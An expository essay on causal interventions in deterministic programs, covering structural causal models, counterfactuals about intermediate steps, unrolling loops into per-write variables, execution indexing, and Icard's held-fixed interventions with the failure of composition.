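# Interventions on the intermediate states of deterministic programs

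## What could have gone differently in a program that always runs the same way?

A deterministic program is one whose text and input together determine everything that happens when it runs, so a second run on the same input repeats the first. The *execution trace* of a run is the ordered record of the values that the program's variables take, and a deterministic program has exactly one trace for each input. Programmers and philosophers still ask what would have happened if a step in the middle had gone differently. One way to answer is to pick an *intermediate variable* (one whose value the program computes during the run and uses in a later step), set it to another value, leave the program's other rules unchanged, and work out what follows. The method comes from the study of causation and has been used in fields such as medicine and economics. Computer scientists have since applied it to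 programs.

The question seems to be about nothing, because a deterministic program has only one possible run on a given input. Suppose a step in that run returned 1. The sentence "if this step had returned 0, the program would have crashed" then describes a run that cannot occur.

Philosophers face the same problem with a deterministic world, where the laws of nature and the starting conditions fix every event. Von Kügelgen, Mohamed and Beckers (2022) point out in *Backtracking Counterfactuals* that for one event to have been different, either something would have had to violate the laws or the starting conditions would have had to differ. Most philosophers have followed David Lewis and accepted the violation. They keep the starting conditions and imagine a "small miracle" that brings the event about locally. The same choice arises for a program, which is a very small deterministic world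 with its input as starting conditions and its text as laws. Unlike the laws of nature, though, a program's laws have been written down by someone and can be edited by anyone.

### A program with a backup

A three-line program can illustrate the question. Every variable is 0 or 1, and := means "compute the right-hand side and store the result under the name on the left".

```
p   := req
q   := req AND NOT p
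out := p OR q
```

The input req might stand for a customer's request to pay, p for the main payment service taking the money, q for a backup service taking it, and out for the bill being paid. The backup acts only if there is a request and the main service has not dealt with it. With req = 1, the trace is p = 1, q = 0, out = 1. With req = 0, all the variables are 0. These are the program's only runs, and the backup acts in neither because p always copies req.

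The payment story comes from *Demystifying Dependence* (Koppel and Jackson, 2020), which examines what programmers mean when they say one piece of software depends on another. The paper matches the story to a standard example from the literature on causation, in which grass gets wet from rain or from a sprinkler that never runs when it has rained. The paper's sprinkler model has separate outside inputs for the weather and the sprinkler. Feeding both from the single input req produces the backup program.

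### Three readings of "otherwise"

For the run with req = 1, we can ask what would have happened had p been 0. The English wording doesn't specify what else has to change, and there are at least three ways to specify it.

The supposition may be about a *different input*. Since p copies req, p could have been 0 only if req had been 0, and then out would be 0 as well. If the main service had not taken the payment, no payment would have been made, because none would have been requested. This kind of reasoning, called "backtracking", keeps the laws and traces every difference back to the starting conditions. Von Kügelgen and colleagues give it a formal treatment and cite psychology experiments in which people switch between backtracking and the miracle reading depending on context. They think the two suit different tasks, and quote the philosopher James Woodward's view that backtracking belongs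 to diagnosis, where one reasons from a symptom to what must have come before it.

However, backtracking has two drawbacks as a way of asking about an intermediate step. First, it may give several answers. In an example from the same paper, X equals a background quantity A, Y equals X + B, and Z equals X + Y + C. The observed values are X = 1, Y = 2 and Z = 2, so A = 1, B = 1 and C = −1. Suppose Y had been 3. If the change came from B, Z would have been 3. If it came from A, X would have been 2 and Z would have been 4. If it came equally from A and B, Z would have been 3.5. Choosing among these answers requires a further rule. Second, backtracking may give no answer. In the backup program, no input makes q equal to 1, so "Had q been 1" has no backtracking reading.

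The program text could also have been different, since the programmer might have written another first line. This is the natural way to read the question when someone is considering a software patch. *Temporal Causal Models as a Model of Computation* (Gladyshev, Alechina and Logan, 2026) proposes a separate operation for this case, which rewrites a rule from some step onward. The paper uses a one-variable example to show that changing values cannot replace this operation. Suppose the rule for X returns 1 at every step, whatever X was before. Setting X to 0 at chosen steps makes it 0 only at those steps, so X returns to 1 after any finite list of settings ends, whereas a new rule that returns 0 keeps X at 0 forever.

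This reading allows too many alternative program texts. A programmer could have written a first line that crashes the machine, so every later value would depend on the first line. Koppel and Jackson argue the same about software modules, where unless we limit which changes count, everything depends on everything else and the question stops being useful.

The remaining possibility is to run the same program on the same input with one step overridden. The customer did ask to pay, so `req` stays at 1. We set `p` to 0, whatever its line would have produced, and the other two lines run as usual. Then `q` and `out` are both 1. The backup service takes the money, so the answer to "had `p` been 0, would the bill have been paid?" has changed from no to yes.

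Interventions on intermediate states make this last reading precise. Physical machines supply real cases of it, though it can look like the most artificial of the three. A "soft error" is a fault in which something such as a cosmic ray flips a bit in memory without damaging the hardware. The machine then continues to follow the program's rules, but from a state that those rules would not have produced. Gladyshev and colleagues mention a recent recall of 6,000 Airbus aircraft after claims that intense solar radiation had corrupted flight-control data. An engineer who wants to know whether a system would survive such a fault is asking about an override, and trying another input or patching the program would not answer her question.

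The distinction between overriding a step and changing the text is less sharp than these labels suggest. In *From Programs to Causal Models* (2017), Icard defines an intervention as a function from one program's code to another's, so by his definition every override is also an edit. But an override may only replace a computation with a value, and it is a supposition about a particular run, whereas a patch is proposed for all runs. In a program that executes each line once, the edit p := 0 and the override of p yield the same run on req = 1. When a loop executes the same line many times, they can yield different runs.

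### Causal models as lists of assignments

The standard formal tool for overrides is the *structural causal model*. In the usual statement, which von Kügelgen and colleagues take from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, a model has three parts: background variables **U**, whose values come from outside the model; inner variables **V**; and a set of functions **F**, one for each inner variable, which gives that variable's value from background variables or other inner variables. Once the background values are set, the functions together must determine a single value for every inner variable. They always do so if no variable depends on itself, directly or through other variables. For the backup program, **U** contains only req, **V** contains p, q and out, and the functions in **F** are the three lines of the program.

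That last step works in general. A *straight-line program* is a fixed list of assignments that a machine executes once each, from top to bottom, with no loops or branches. Koppel and Jackson note that a causal model without circles can be read as such a program. Without circles, the variables can be listed so that each comes after the variables its equation depends on. If the equations are written as assignments in that order, the values each line needs are available when the machine reaches it, so running the program solves the equations. Conversely, each assignment in a straight-line program is an equation for the variable on its left, though if the program stores two values under one name, the second needs a new name. Programs with loops and branches take more work. *Probabilistic Reasoning across the Causal Hierarchy* (2020) reports an equivalence between causal models and a restricted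 class of simulation programs, which must, among other conditions, produce a solution under every intervention.

An *intervention* replaces a variable's equation, usually with a constant, and leaves all the other equations unchanged. It is written do(X = x). In a straight-line program, this means replacing the right-hand side of one assignment with a constant. A constant depends on no other variables, so the lines can stay in the same order, and running the edited program still solves the edited equations. The requirement that the other equations stay unchanged is called invariance or modularity, as in *Interventionist Counterfactuals on Causal Teams* (2019). If setting p also changed the rule for q, we could learn nothing from do(p = 0) about what the original program does when p is 0.

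The direction of the equations also matters. Here p = req is an assignment that sets p from req, not req from p. Intervening to set p to 0 removes that assignment, so req keeps the value it had. If p = req were treated as algebra, it could be solved for either side, and adding p = 0 would force req to be 0, which is the backtracking answer again.

The counterfactual "Y would have been y, had X been x" is true of a run with background values **u** if solving the edited equations with the same **u** gives Y the value y. B *counterfactually depends* on A if some intervention on A changes the value of B.

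### What the backup program does under intervention

Under do(p = 0), with req still at 1, the program becomes p := 0; q := req AND NOT p; out := p OR q. Then q is 1 AND NOT 0, which is 1, and out is 0 OR 1, which is also 1. Under do(p = 0, q = 0), the first two lines assign constants, and out is 0 OR 0, which is 0. The table lists these runs with the two that can actually occur.

| Run | req | p | q | out |
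|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary run, req = 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Ordinary run, req = 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| req = 1, do(p = 0) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| req = 1, do(p = 0, q = 0) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Neither of the lower two rows occurs on any input. The do(p = 0) row combines p = 0 with q = 1, which no input produces. The last row has the same values for p, q and out as the ordinary run with req = 0 and differs only in its input. In the last row, a customer asks to pay and both services fail to respond.

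When req = 1, q depends counterfactually on p, and the output depends on p and q together but on neither individually. It does not depend on p because the backup makes up for the loss of p, and it does not depend on q because setting q to 1 while p is 1 leaves out at 1.

None of this could be recovered from traces alone. If the second line is replaced by q := 0, the new program has the same traces as the old one on both inputs, so an optimising compiler could make the swap. Under do(p = 0), however, the new program gives out = 0 where the old one gives 1. Working out what a program would have done under an override can therefore require its equations, even when all its traces are available.

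### Who needs an answer

Gladyshev and colleagues write that the study of computation typically lacks a formal framework for asking why a computation led to its outcome, or what would have happened had a step been different. This understates the earlier work a little, since Icard had already defined interventions on programs, but it is a fair description of the theory of computation, which has concentrated on what programs can compute and what resources they need. Two groups of people have also wanted to answer the causal and counterfactual questions.

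One group looks for the causes of failures. In *Isolating Cause-Effect Chains from Computer Programs*, Zeller (2002) treats a failing run as a sequence of program states, each causing the next until the failure appears, and asks which variables and values in those states were relevant to the failure. Varying the input is often enough to find out. But Zeller warns, in a chapter on the same technique in his textbook *Why Programs Fail*, that a difference in the input sometimes gives few clues to the nature of the error. In those cases, the search has to move to the states between the input and the failure.

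Suppose the failure in the backup program is out = 1, a charge that should never have gone through. Overriding p alone does not remove it, and neither does overriding q alone, so a search that tests one variable at a time would rule out both. This is an old problem in the philosophy of causation. Andreas and Günther, in *The Epochetic Analysis of Causation Compared to Counterfactual Accounts*, observe that an effect does not counterfactually depend on a redundant cause, and they take this to refute the simple view that causation is such dependence. Deciding whether p was nonetheless an *actual cause* of the charge, meaning a cause of this result in this particular run, requires a definition that handles backups.

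The other group wants to know when a physical system really carries out a computation. In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) ask what it would take for a brain, among other systems, to implement a given algorithm. Early answers required only that the system's states map onto the computation's states so that the transitions match. Critics replied with triviality arguments, claiming that nearly every system passes this test for nearly every computation, and many philosophers concluded that the test had to be stricter.

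Interventions are an obvious candidate for the missing strictness. Suppose a sealed device's lamps show the backup program's values on both inputs. The lamps would look the same if the device ran the version with q := 0, and only overriding p would reveal the difference. Chater and Oaksford (2013), in *Programs as causal models*, argue that programs have a causal structure that supports counterfactuals. Geiger and colleagues likewise treat computational explanation as a kind of causal explanation, but acknowledge that others, including the philosopher Gualtiero Piccinini, explicitly deny this. It is therefore disputed whether what the device would do under an override bears on which program it is running.

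## How is an execution trace turned into a causal model?

In a straight-line program each assignment runs once, so the program's lines can serve directly as the equations of a causal model. This doesn't work for a loop, because one line writes to the same variable several times, and the number of times may depend on values computed during the run. A small counting program shows how the model has to change.

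```
n := 2
k := 0
while n is not 0:
    n := n - 1
    k := k + 1
```

This countdown program takes no input, so it has only one possible run. The loop makes two passes, n goes from 2 to 1 to 0, and the program stops with k = 2. If we set n to 5 after the first pass and let the loop continue, it makes five more passes and k ends at 6. If we set n to −1 instead, the loop never stops, because n keeps decreasing and never reaches 0. A causal model of the run should give both of these results.

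### One variable for each write

During the run, n takes three values, but a variable in a structural causal model has only one. Read as an equation, n = n − 1 has no solution. The model therefore needs a new variable each time an instruction writes to a location in memory. Compilers do something similar with static single assignment, which gives the result of each assignment in the program text its own name. That doesn't provide enough names for a model of a run, because a line inside a loop appears once in the text but runs many times.

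Let n₀ be the starting value of n and nᵢ the value that pass i assigns to it, and define k₀ and kᵢ the same way for k. Let cᵢ be the result of the loop test before pass i, which is 1 if the pass runs and 0 if the loop ends.

Each write gets a new variable, and the instruction that made the write supplies the variable's equation. The line n := n - 1 becomes n₁ = n₀ − 1 in the first pass and n₂ = n₁ − 1 in the second. The right-hand side contains the values that the instruction read, each coming from the latest write to its location. Arrows from each variable read to the variable written form the data part of the causal graph.

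The level of detail in this graph depends on what counts as a write. A source line may compute 2*(x + 2) in one assignment, while the processor first computes x + 2 and stores it in a register. *A Language for Counterfactual Generative Models* (Tavares, Koppel and colleagues, 2021) presents OmegaC, a programming language with a built-in operator for interventions. The paper lists as a limitation that OmegaC cannot intervene on a value like x + 2, which has no name in the program.

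An arrow shows that an instruction read a value, but the value may not affect the result. For example, x − x is 0 whatever x is. No general procedure can find all such arrows. Icard proves this with a program that runs an arbitrary computation on X₁ and writes the result to X₂. X₁ is a direct cause of X₂ exactly when the computation is not constant, and no algorithm can decide that for every computation. A search through pairs of interventions will eventually find a difference if one exists, but otherwise it may run forever.

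Data arrows alone also give the wrong answer for the countdown program. The value of n determines how many times the line k := k + 1 runs, so setting n₁ to 5 can change k. But the line reads only k, so the arrows into k₂ lead back through k₁ to k₀, and the graph has no path from n to k.

The missing arrows come from *control dependence*. In *Efficient Program Execution Indexing*, Xin, Sumner and Zhang explain that a statement control-depends on another, usually a test or a function call, if the other directly decides whether it runs. Each pass of the countdown loop depends on the test before it, and so does the next test, because the program tests again only if the loop has not ended. Indentation does not reliably show these dependences. In an example from the same paper, an if statement contains a return, which leaves the function early. The code after the if runs only when the condition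 is false, so it depends on the condition even though it is outside the if.

With both kinds of arrow in place, the model of the countdown program is as follows, where ⊥ means "not executed".

```
n₀ = 2
k₀ = 0
c₁ = 1 if n₀ ≠ 0, otherwise 0

for every i ≥ 1:
  if cᵢ = 1:   nᵢ = nᵢ₋₁ − 1
               kᵢ = kᵢ₋₁ + 1
               cᵢ₊₁ = 1 if nᵢ ≠ 0, otherwise 0
  otherwise:   nᵢ = ⊥,  kᵢ = ⊥,  cᵢ₊₁ = ⊥
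```

After an intervention on n₁, later passes still compute n₂, n₃ and the rest by their own equations.

| Run | n₁ | n₂ | n₃ | n₆ | n₇ | Final k |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual run | 1 | 0 | ⊥ | ⊥ | ⊥ | 2 |
| do(n₁ = 5) | 5 | 4 | 3 | 0 | ⊥ | 6 |
| do(n₁ = −1) | −1 | −2 | −3 | −6 | −7 | none |

### What the trace leaves out

As with the backup program, a different program can produce the same trace but respond differently to an intervention. Replacing n - 1 with n div 2, which halves n and drops any remainder, leaves the trace unchanged, but setting n₁ to 5 then makes k end at 4 instead of 6.

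In *Whole Execution Traces and Their Applications*, Zhang and Gupta combine a run's control flow, values, addresses and dependences in one representation. This fuller record can show that n₁ was computed from n₀, but we still need the instruction itself to tell whether the program used subtraction or halving.

Tavares and colleagues designed the language OmegaC to meet the same need to keep equations as well as values. In most languages, running x := 0 and then y := x stores 0 under y, so a later change to x does not affect y. OmegaC instead stores the expression that defines y, together with the definitions it relies on, and computes the value only when it is needed. To evaluate y under do(x = 1), OmegaC changes the stored definition of x and then computes y, which gives 1.

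Even with the right equation for every recorded step, the model would be too small, because the trace has two passes and the program makes six when n₁ = 5. If we kept only the recorded steps and recomputed their values, we would get n₂ = 4 and k₂ = 2, and then run out of equations while n was still above 0. The equations for passes 3 to 6 have to come from the program.

The recorded arrows can also be incomplete. If a line writes to the i-th cell of an array, changing i sends the value to a different cell, where other instructions may read it.

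A program can fail because it skipped a step that it should have run. Xin and colleagues call this an execution omission error, and point out that a tracing tool cannot trace a statement that never ran. They describe an existing technique for handling these errors, which reverses the outcome of a conditional test and checks whether a later value changes.

### Steps that only some runs contain

The actual run has no third pass, so n₃ takes the value ⊥. This ensures that every variable has a value in every run. Ibeling and Icard (2019), in *On Open-Universe Causal Reasoning*, do the same for objects that may not exist. In their example, a radar operator's model of the sky, the position of the 77th aircraft takes a special "undefined" value if there are fewer than 77 aircraft.

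One could also carry the last value forward, so that k₃ = k₂ = 2 after the loop has stopped. The final result is then the value at which k settles. But this makes a pass that never ran look the same as one that ran and left k unchanged.

Neither convention determines how many variables to include. The model needs six passes for n₁ = 5 and 1,001 for n₁ = 1000. Someone who knows that n₁ will never exceed 100 can include only 101 passes. But n₁ = 1000 and n₁ = −1 would be indistinguishable in that model, since in both cases the loop is still running after the last pass included.

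This is the main reason Tavares and colleagues think causal graphs are too weak for general programs. They argue that such graphs are equivalent to straight-line programs, so they have no branches or loops and cannot express models in which the number of variables is unknown. Their claim about branches is too strong. An equation can distinguish cases, as the one for nᵢ does, so a fixed graph can represent branches in any program whose runs have a maximum length. If there is no maximum, a finite graph cannot represent every run.

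In an earlier draft of the paper, Tavares and colleagues add that a fixed graph limits interventions to places chosen in advance. An ecologist might instead want to know what would happen if she released wolves as soon as the rabbit population reached a threshold. The equivalent here is to set n to 5 the first time it drops below 2, in whichever pass that happens.

A model can also have infinitely many variables instead of a cut-off. Icard uses such a model for a race between a tortoise and a hare. The tortoise starts one unit ahead and moves one unit per time step. The hare jumps between 1 and 7 units with probability 1/4 and otherwise stays put, and the loop runs until the hare catches up. Each animal has a position variable for every time step, which gives two infinite chains of variables.

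In the run Icard considers, the hare jumps 1 unit, rests, jumps 3 units and catches the tortoise at time 3. Had the hare not moved at time 1, the same later random draws would have left it at 3 with the tortoise at 4, so the race would have continued. It would then have a 3/14 chance of catching up at time 4, because it must jump (1 in 4) and cover at least two units (6 in 7). We can give only a probability for that step because the actual run ended before that draw. In a deterministic program, the code determines what every further pass would do, so no probability is needed.

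### Matching steps between runs

When we use the names n₁ and n₂, we assume that pass 2 of one run corresponds to pass 2 of another. Simpler ways of matching steps, such as by step number, fail. Suppose the program's last line prints k, and we number every assignment, test and print in the order they run. In the actual run, printing is step 10. If we set n₁ to 5, step 10 is the subtraction in the third pass, and printing is step 22.

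Many debugging tools identify a step by its line and how many times that line has run, as in "the second time line 4 ran". Xin and colleagues show how this can fail too. Their example program reads from a file inside a loop and once more after it, using the same read instruction throughout. The original run goes through the loop twice, so it makes three reads. A programmer replays the run from a log of the data but forces the first loop test to fail, which leaves only the read after the loop. That read is now the first execution of the read instruction, so a tool that counts executions gives it the data from the first read of the original run instead of the third.

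*Execution indexing* matches steps between runs by naming each step after the chain of tests and calls inside which it ran. The loop test appears once in the chain for a read in the first pass and twice in the chain for a read in the second. The read after the loop has no loop test in its chain in either run, so its names in the two runs match. The call stack, a list of the functions currently running, could not distinguish the two reads inside the loop because it is the same for both.

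Xin and colleagues derive these chains from control dependence, so control dependence can name the causal model's variables as well as provide arrows between them. In the countdown program, the steps of pass 2 match across the two runs, as do the printing steps, but passes 3 to 6 of the longer run have no counterparts in the shorter one.

Matching steps by nesting does not always give the match a person wants. For example, a loop might serve a queue of customers. If the first customer had stayed at home, matching by nesting would pair the second customer's service in that run with the first customer's service in the original run, since both happen in pass 1. Xin and colleagues let users add program values to the index for such cases, and here the customer's name would do. The program text therefore does not fix the correspondence on its own, and a claim that "this step" would have gone differently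 depends partly on which step of the other run is matched to it.

Tavares and colleagues ran into the same problem with OmegaC, whose programs can draw on a numbered list of random values. One program uses values 1 to 5 as the digits of a number, then multiplies that number by value 6. If an intervention sets the number of digits to 4, the program multiplies by value 5 instead, which had been a digit. They fix this by identifying each draw by its place in the program and a counter, so the factor stays the same. This works for the example, but it resembles the line-by-line counting that failed for the file reads. OmegaC starts new counters each time it begins sampling another random variable, which should prevent some mismatches but perhaps not all.

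Sumner and Zhang argue in *Memory Indexing* that memory locations also need to be matched between runs. A pointer holds the address of another location, and the same object may have different addresses in two runs. Purdue University's *Execution Indexing and Its Application in Debugging* gives copying a pointer's value from one run to another as an example of an unreliable intervention.

### Infinitely many variables and runs that never end

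Ibeling and Icard formalize the endless family of variables. Their models have a countably infinite set of variables, each with a function and a time, which is a natural number. A variable's function may use only variables with earlier times. In the countdown model, n₀ and k₀ can have time 0, cᵢ time 2i − 1, and nᵢ and kᵢ time 2i. Every chain of dependence then leads back to a starting point in finitely many steps, so we can compute the values in order, and the model has exactly one solution. An intervention may set infinitely many variables at once, but it doesn't change their times, so the altered model also has exactly one solution.

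For the models they compare with programs, Ibeling and Icard also require a single algorithm that can compute any variable from the others. There is no preset limit on how many earlier variables the algorithm can read, but it reads only finitely many each time because it must stop with an answer.

These models are provably equivalent to a class of programs that write each variable at most once. For every model there is a program in the class with the same solution under every computable intervention, and for every such program there is a matching model. The programs must have a solution under every computable intervention, influence must run only forward in time, and setting a variable to the value it would have had anyway must change nothing.

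The proof includes a way to extract equations by running the program, without inspecting its instructions. The equation for X gives the value that the program writes to X when all the other variables are held at given values. For example, a write-once version of the countdown program would write 4 to n₂ if n₁ were held at 5 and c₂ at 1.

An endless loop still has a complete solution in such a model. Under do(n₁ = −1), the equations give nᵢ = −i and kᵢ = i for every pass, and a computer can find any particular value, such as k₁₀₀₀ = 1000, in finite time. Only the final value of k is missing, because a variable for the end of an unbounded loop would need a time later than that of every kᵢ, and no natural number is large enough. Even for the ordinary two-pass run, a program that writes out all the values in this form never halts, because it must write ⊥ for pass 3 and every later pass.

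Icard's earlier definition gives variables values only if the program halts, so even k₃ would be undefined under do(n₁ = −1). His example of a race between a hare and a tortoise shows that a general halting requirement can be awkward, because it may separate programs that are practically indistinguishable. In one program, the hare catches the tortoise with probability 1, and the program halts. If the tortoise moves even slightly faster, there is a positive probability that the hare never catches it and the program runs forever.

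A step that never finishes is harder to model. Suppose the loop called a routine that ran forever whenever n was negative. Under do(n₁ = −1), the second pass would never produce a value for n₂, and the model would have no solution. Ibeling and Icard exclude programs that "crash" in this way and leave the logic of the wider class open. If a solution always exists, either k₂ would have been 2 or it would have been something else, but neither has to be true if the run can crash. No algorithm can check every program for such crashes, because it would have to solve the halting problem.

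## What follows when one step is set to another value?

When we set n to 5 after the first pass of the countdown program, k ended at 6, because the later passes still subtracted 1 from n. If we also blocked every later write to n, the line `n := n - 1` would still run, but n would stay at 5, so the loop test would succeed every time and the program would never halt.

A *one-step intervention* sets a variable at one moment and lets later steps overwrite it. A *held-fixed intervention* also blocks the later writes. "Had n been 5" could mean either. A cosmic ray that flips a bit in memory makes a one-step change, because the program can still overwrite the bit. A damaged memory cell that no longer accepts writes is closer to a held-fixed intervention.

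In the model with one variable for each write, the two interventions are do(n₁ = 5) and do(n₁ = 5, n₂ = 5, n₃ = 5, …). The two kinds of intervention have the same effect in the backup program, because it writes each variable only once and reads it only after that write.

### Holding variables fixed in a Turing machine

Icard defines interventions on programs as held-fixed interventions. His programs are Turing machines, idealised computers that read and write symbols one cell at a time on an unlimited tape. The tape stores infinitely many variables X₀, X₁, X₂, …, each a natural number, and only finitely many are above 0 at the start. If the machine halts, the values left on the tape are its output.

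His interventions are computable functions that map one program's code to another's. Each adds instructions at the beginning that write the chosen values onto the tape. It also adds a routine before every original instruction that checks whether the current cell belongs to a chosen variable. If it does, the machine moves along the tape and changes its internal state as the original instruction requires, but leaves the cell unchanged.

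The variable therefore keeps the held value from the first instruction to the last. In the countdown program, even the opening line `n := 2` has no effect while we hold n.

| Intervention on the countdown program | Final n | Final k |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 2 |
| Set n to 5 once, after the first pass | 0 | 6 |
| Set n to 0 once, after the first pass | 0 | 1 |
| Hold n at 5 | none | none |
| Hold n at 0 | 0 | 0 |

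### Which variables directly cause which?

Icard uses these interventions to define direct causes. Xᵢ is a direct cause of Xⱼ if there are two interventions that fix every variable except Xⱼ, differ only in the value they give Xᵢ, and lead to different final values of Xⱼ.

Under this definition, n is not a direct cause of k in the countdown program, even though changing n at a single step can change k. To test for direct causation, we hold n at various values and compare the final values of k. Holding n at 0 gives k = 0. Holding it at any other number gives a run that never halts, so k has no final value. Every halting run therefore ends with the same value of k. We could count "no final value" as different from 0, but then Icard's first result about direct causes would be false.

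Direct causation is *semi-decidable*, meaning that an algorithm can confirm every case where Xᵢ is a direct cause of Xⱼ, but no algorithm can also rule out every case where it isn't. The algorithm confirms these cases by searching through pairs of interventions, as mentioned in the previous section. A computer can list all the relevant pairs because each intervention gives a non-zero value to only finitely many variables. Since a run might never end, the computer alternates between pairs instead of finishing one before starting the next, giving each a few more steps in turn and adding new pairs as it goes.

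No algorithm can decide direct causation in general, because it could also be used to decide whether an arbitrary computation is constant, which is impossible. For any program M, there is a computation that takes a number t and returns 1 if M halts within t steps and 0 otherwise. This computation is constant exactly when M never halts, so a test for constancy would solve the halting problem.

A computer can therefore list all the arrows of any program's causal graph, though it may never be able to confirm that an arrow is missing. A graph whose arrows a computer can list is called *computably enumerable*. Icard's second result is that every computably enumerable graph on these variables is the causal graph of some program.

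His proof describes such a program. It looks for the first two non-zero variables. The earlier one is the target if it contains 1 and the source if it contains more than 1, and the later one takes the other role. The program then searches the list of arrows for one from source to target. If it finds the arrow, it copies the source's value into the target and halts; otherwise it searches forever. Suppose the list contains an arrow from Xₙ to Xₘ. If we start Xₘ at 1, hold Xₙ at 2, and keep all other variables at 0, Xₘ ends at 2. If we hold Xₙ at 3 instead, Xₘ ends at 3.

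As sketched, though, the program can also create arrows that are not on the list. Suppose the list contains only X₁ → X₂ and X₂ → X₃, X₃ starts at 1, and we hold X₂ at 5. If we hold X₁ at 0, the first two non-zero variables are X₂ and X₃, so X₃ becomes 5. If we hold X₁ at 7, the first two are X₁ and X₂. The copy into X₂ has no effect because we are holding X₂, and the program halts with X₃ still at 1. X₁ therefore counts as a direct cause of X₃, although X₁ → X₃ is not on the list.

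The theorem still holds, because the program is easy to repair. X₀ and X₁ can each store a code for the intended arrow alongside their other contents, and the program can be written to run forever if the two codes differ. Changing a single variable then can't redirect the copying in a run that halts.

Computably enumerable graphs may contain cycles, so the theorem allows programs whose variables influence one another in a loop. The causal models in the earlier sections had no cycles.

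### Bea, Cam and the composition rule

Icard's main example has such a circle. Alf has two neighbours, Bea and Cam, who would each want to help him if he were in trouble, unless the other was already helping. On hearing of trouble, each looks once to see whether the other is there. A neighbour who doesn't see the other prepares to help and eventually goes, without looking again.

The program has five variables, which all start at 0. A means that Alf is in trouble. B means that Bea goes to help, and C means that Cam goes to help. D means that Bea intends to go, and E means that Cam intends to go.

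```
1.  if A = 1 and C = 0:  D := 1
2.  if A = 1 and B = 0:  E := 1
3.  B := D
4.  C := E
```

The table follows the program under two interventions.

| Line | do(A = 1) | do(A = 1, B = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Start | A = 1, others 0 | A = 1, B = 1, others 0 |
| 1 | C is 0, so D becomes 1 | C is 0, so D becomes 1 |
| 2 | B is 0, so E becomes 1 | B is 1, so E stays 0 |
| 3 | B becomes 1 | B stays 1 |
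| 4 | C becomes 1 | C stays 0 |

Icard thinks two sentences are intuitively true of the story: "If Alf were in trouble, both neighbours would go" and "If Alf were in trouble and Bea were going, Cam would stay at home."

Together they break a rule called *composition*. Under this rule, adding an intervention that sets a variable to the value it would have had anyway changes nothing. For example, if do(A = 1) leads to B = 1 and C = 1, then do(A = 1, B = 1) must also lead to C = 1.

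*Axiomatizing Causal Reasoning* (Halpern, 2014) includes composition among the axioms for structural causal models. Composition holds when the equations always have exactly one solution. Suppose B is 1 in the solution under do(A = 1). If we then replace B's equation with B = 1, that solution still satisfies all the equations. It is the only solution, so C has the same value as before.

Icard's intervention sets B to 1 before line 2 reads it. Without the intervention, B becomes 1 only at line 3, after Cam has looked. The intervention also blocks later writes to B, but this makes no difference here because line 3 would have written 1 anyway. Setting B to 1 just once, at the start of the run, would also have kept Cam at home.

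The countdown program also violates composition, with only one intervention. Its ordinary run ends with n = 0 and k = 2. By composition, holding n at 0 should leave k at 2, but the loop never starts and k ends at 0.

Another of Halpern's axioms, *reversibility*, fails for Bea and Cam. With A held at 1 throughout, holding B at 1 gives C = 0, and holding C at 0 gives B = 1. Reversibility then implies that C is 0 when we hold neither B nor C. But in that case both neighbours go, so C is 1.

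The causal graph is a cycle from B to E to C to D and back to B, even though the program only runs four lines from top to bottom. Cam's intention depends on whether Bea is there, and whether Cam goes depends on that intention. Bea's intention and going depend on Cam in the same way.

### Giving the variables times

The circle appears because B stands both for whether Bea is already helping when Cam looks and for whether she ends up going. If we call these B₀ and B₁ and split C the same way, the program becomes an ordinary causal model.

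```
D  = 1 if A = 1 and C₀ = 0, otherwise 0
E  = 1 if A = 1 and B₀ = 0, otherwise 0
B₁ = D
C₁ = E
```

B₀ and C₀ are 0 unless we set them. Under do(A = 1), both B₁ and C₁ are 1. Adding B₁ = 1 to the intervention leaves C₁ at 1, as composition requires. Adding B₀ = 1 changes C₁ to 0, but composition does not apply because B₀ was 0 under do(A = 1). The model also no longer contains a cycle, since nothing in it affects B₀ or C₀.

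Ibeling and Icard (2018), in *On the Conditional Logic of Simulation Models*, agree that the example depends on an ambiguity about when Bea is going to help, and that time indices remove it. They still don't require the indices, because it seems too strict to them to make temporal information explicit in every case. They also point out that we may not know the order of events inside a program. For instance, an image generator asked for a cityscape might produce one with blue skies and clouds, but produce no clouds when asked for a cityscape with a blue sky.

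The image example isn't entirely convincing, because a request for a blue sky and a blue sky in the finished picture could also be separate variables. The general point about ignorance is stronger, but it doesn't apply when we have the program's text and input, because unrolling the run gives every write an index. Someone asking about a particular step of a known program can usually say which write she means. But Icard also wants to explain ordinary conditional sentences, which often don't state the time.

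### The logic of held-fixed interventions

Ibeling and Icard identify which general rules about interventions on programs are left if composition fails. Their result covers variables that are 0 or 1 and interventions that hold finitely many of them fixed. They write [α]β for "if we held the variables as α specifies, β would be true when the program halted".

[α]β is true if β holds at the end of every halting run under α, so it is true when no run halts. The countdown program never halts with n held at 5, so if the definition is extended to larger numbers, both "k would be 6" and "k would not be 6" are true of it. A second form, ⟨α⟩β, is true only if at least one halting run ends with β, so both claims are false under it.

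The axioms they use, in addition to ordinary propositional logic, are as follows.

| Axiom | Formula | Programs it holds for |
|---|---|---|
| R | [α]α | All |
| K | [α](β → γ) → ([α]β → [α]γ) | All |
| F | ⟨α⟩β → [α]β | Deterministic |
| D | [α]β → ⟨α⟩β | Those that halt on every input under every intervention |

By R, a held variable ends with the value at which we held it. We can use K and a rule of inference to draw logical conclusions about the end of a run. By F, whatever is true at the end of one halting run under a given intervention is true at the end of all of them, because a deterministic program has at most one such run. D holds only if a halting run exists.

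Adding F, D, both or neither to R and K gives four systems, one for each of four classes of programs. The completeness theorem is that each system proves exactly the formulas that are true of every program in its class. Even the strongest system can't prove Composition, because Composition is false of the program for Bea and Cam, which is deterministic and always halts.

To prove the theorem, Ibeling and Icard show how to build a program that satisfies any formula consistent with the axioms. The program first tests which of its variables an intervention is holding fixed. For each relevant variable, it saves the current value, tries to write the opposite value, and checks whether the variable has changed. If it hasn't, an intervention is holding it fixed. The program then runs a branch written for that intervention, which produces the results the formula requires.

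This construction shows why the logic is so weak. A program that tests for interventions can take another branch when a variable is held at exactly the value it would have had anyway, so its results under one intervention need not be related to its results under another. Excluding such programs from a theory of causation because they are contrived would not restore composition, since it also fails in the countdown program and the one for Bea and Cam, neither of which tests for interventions.

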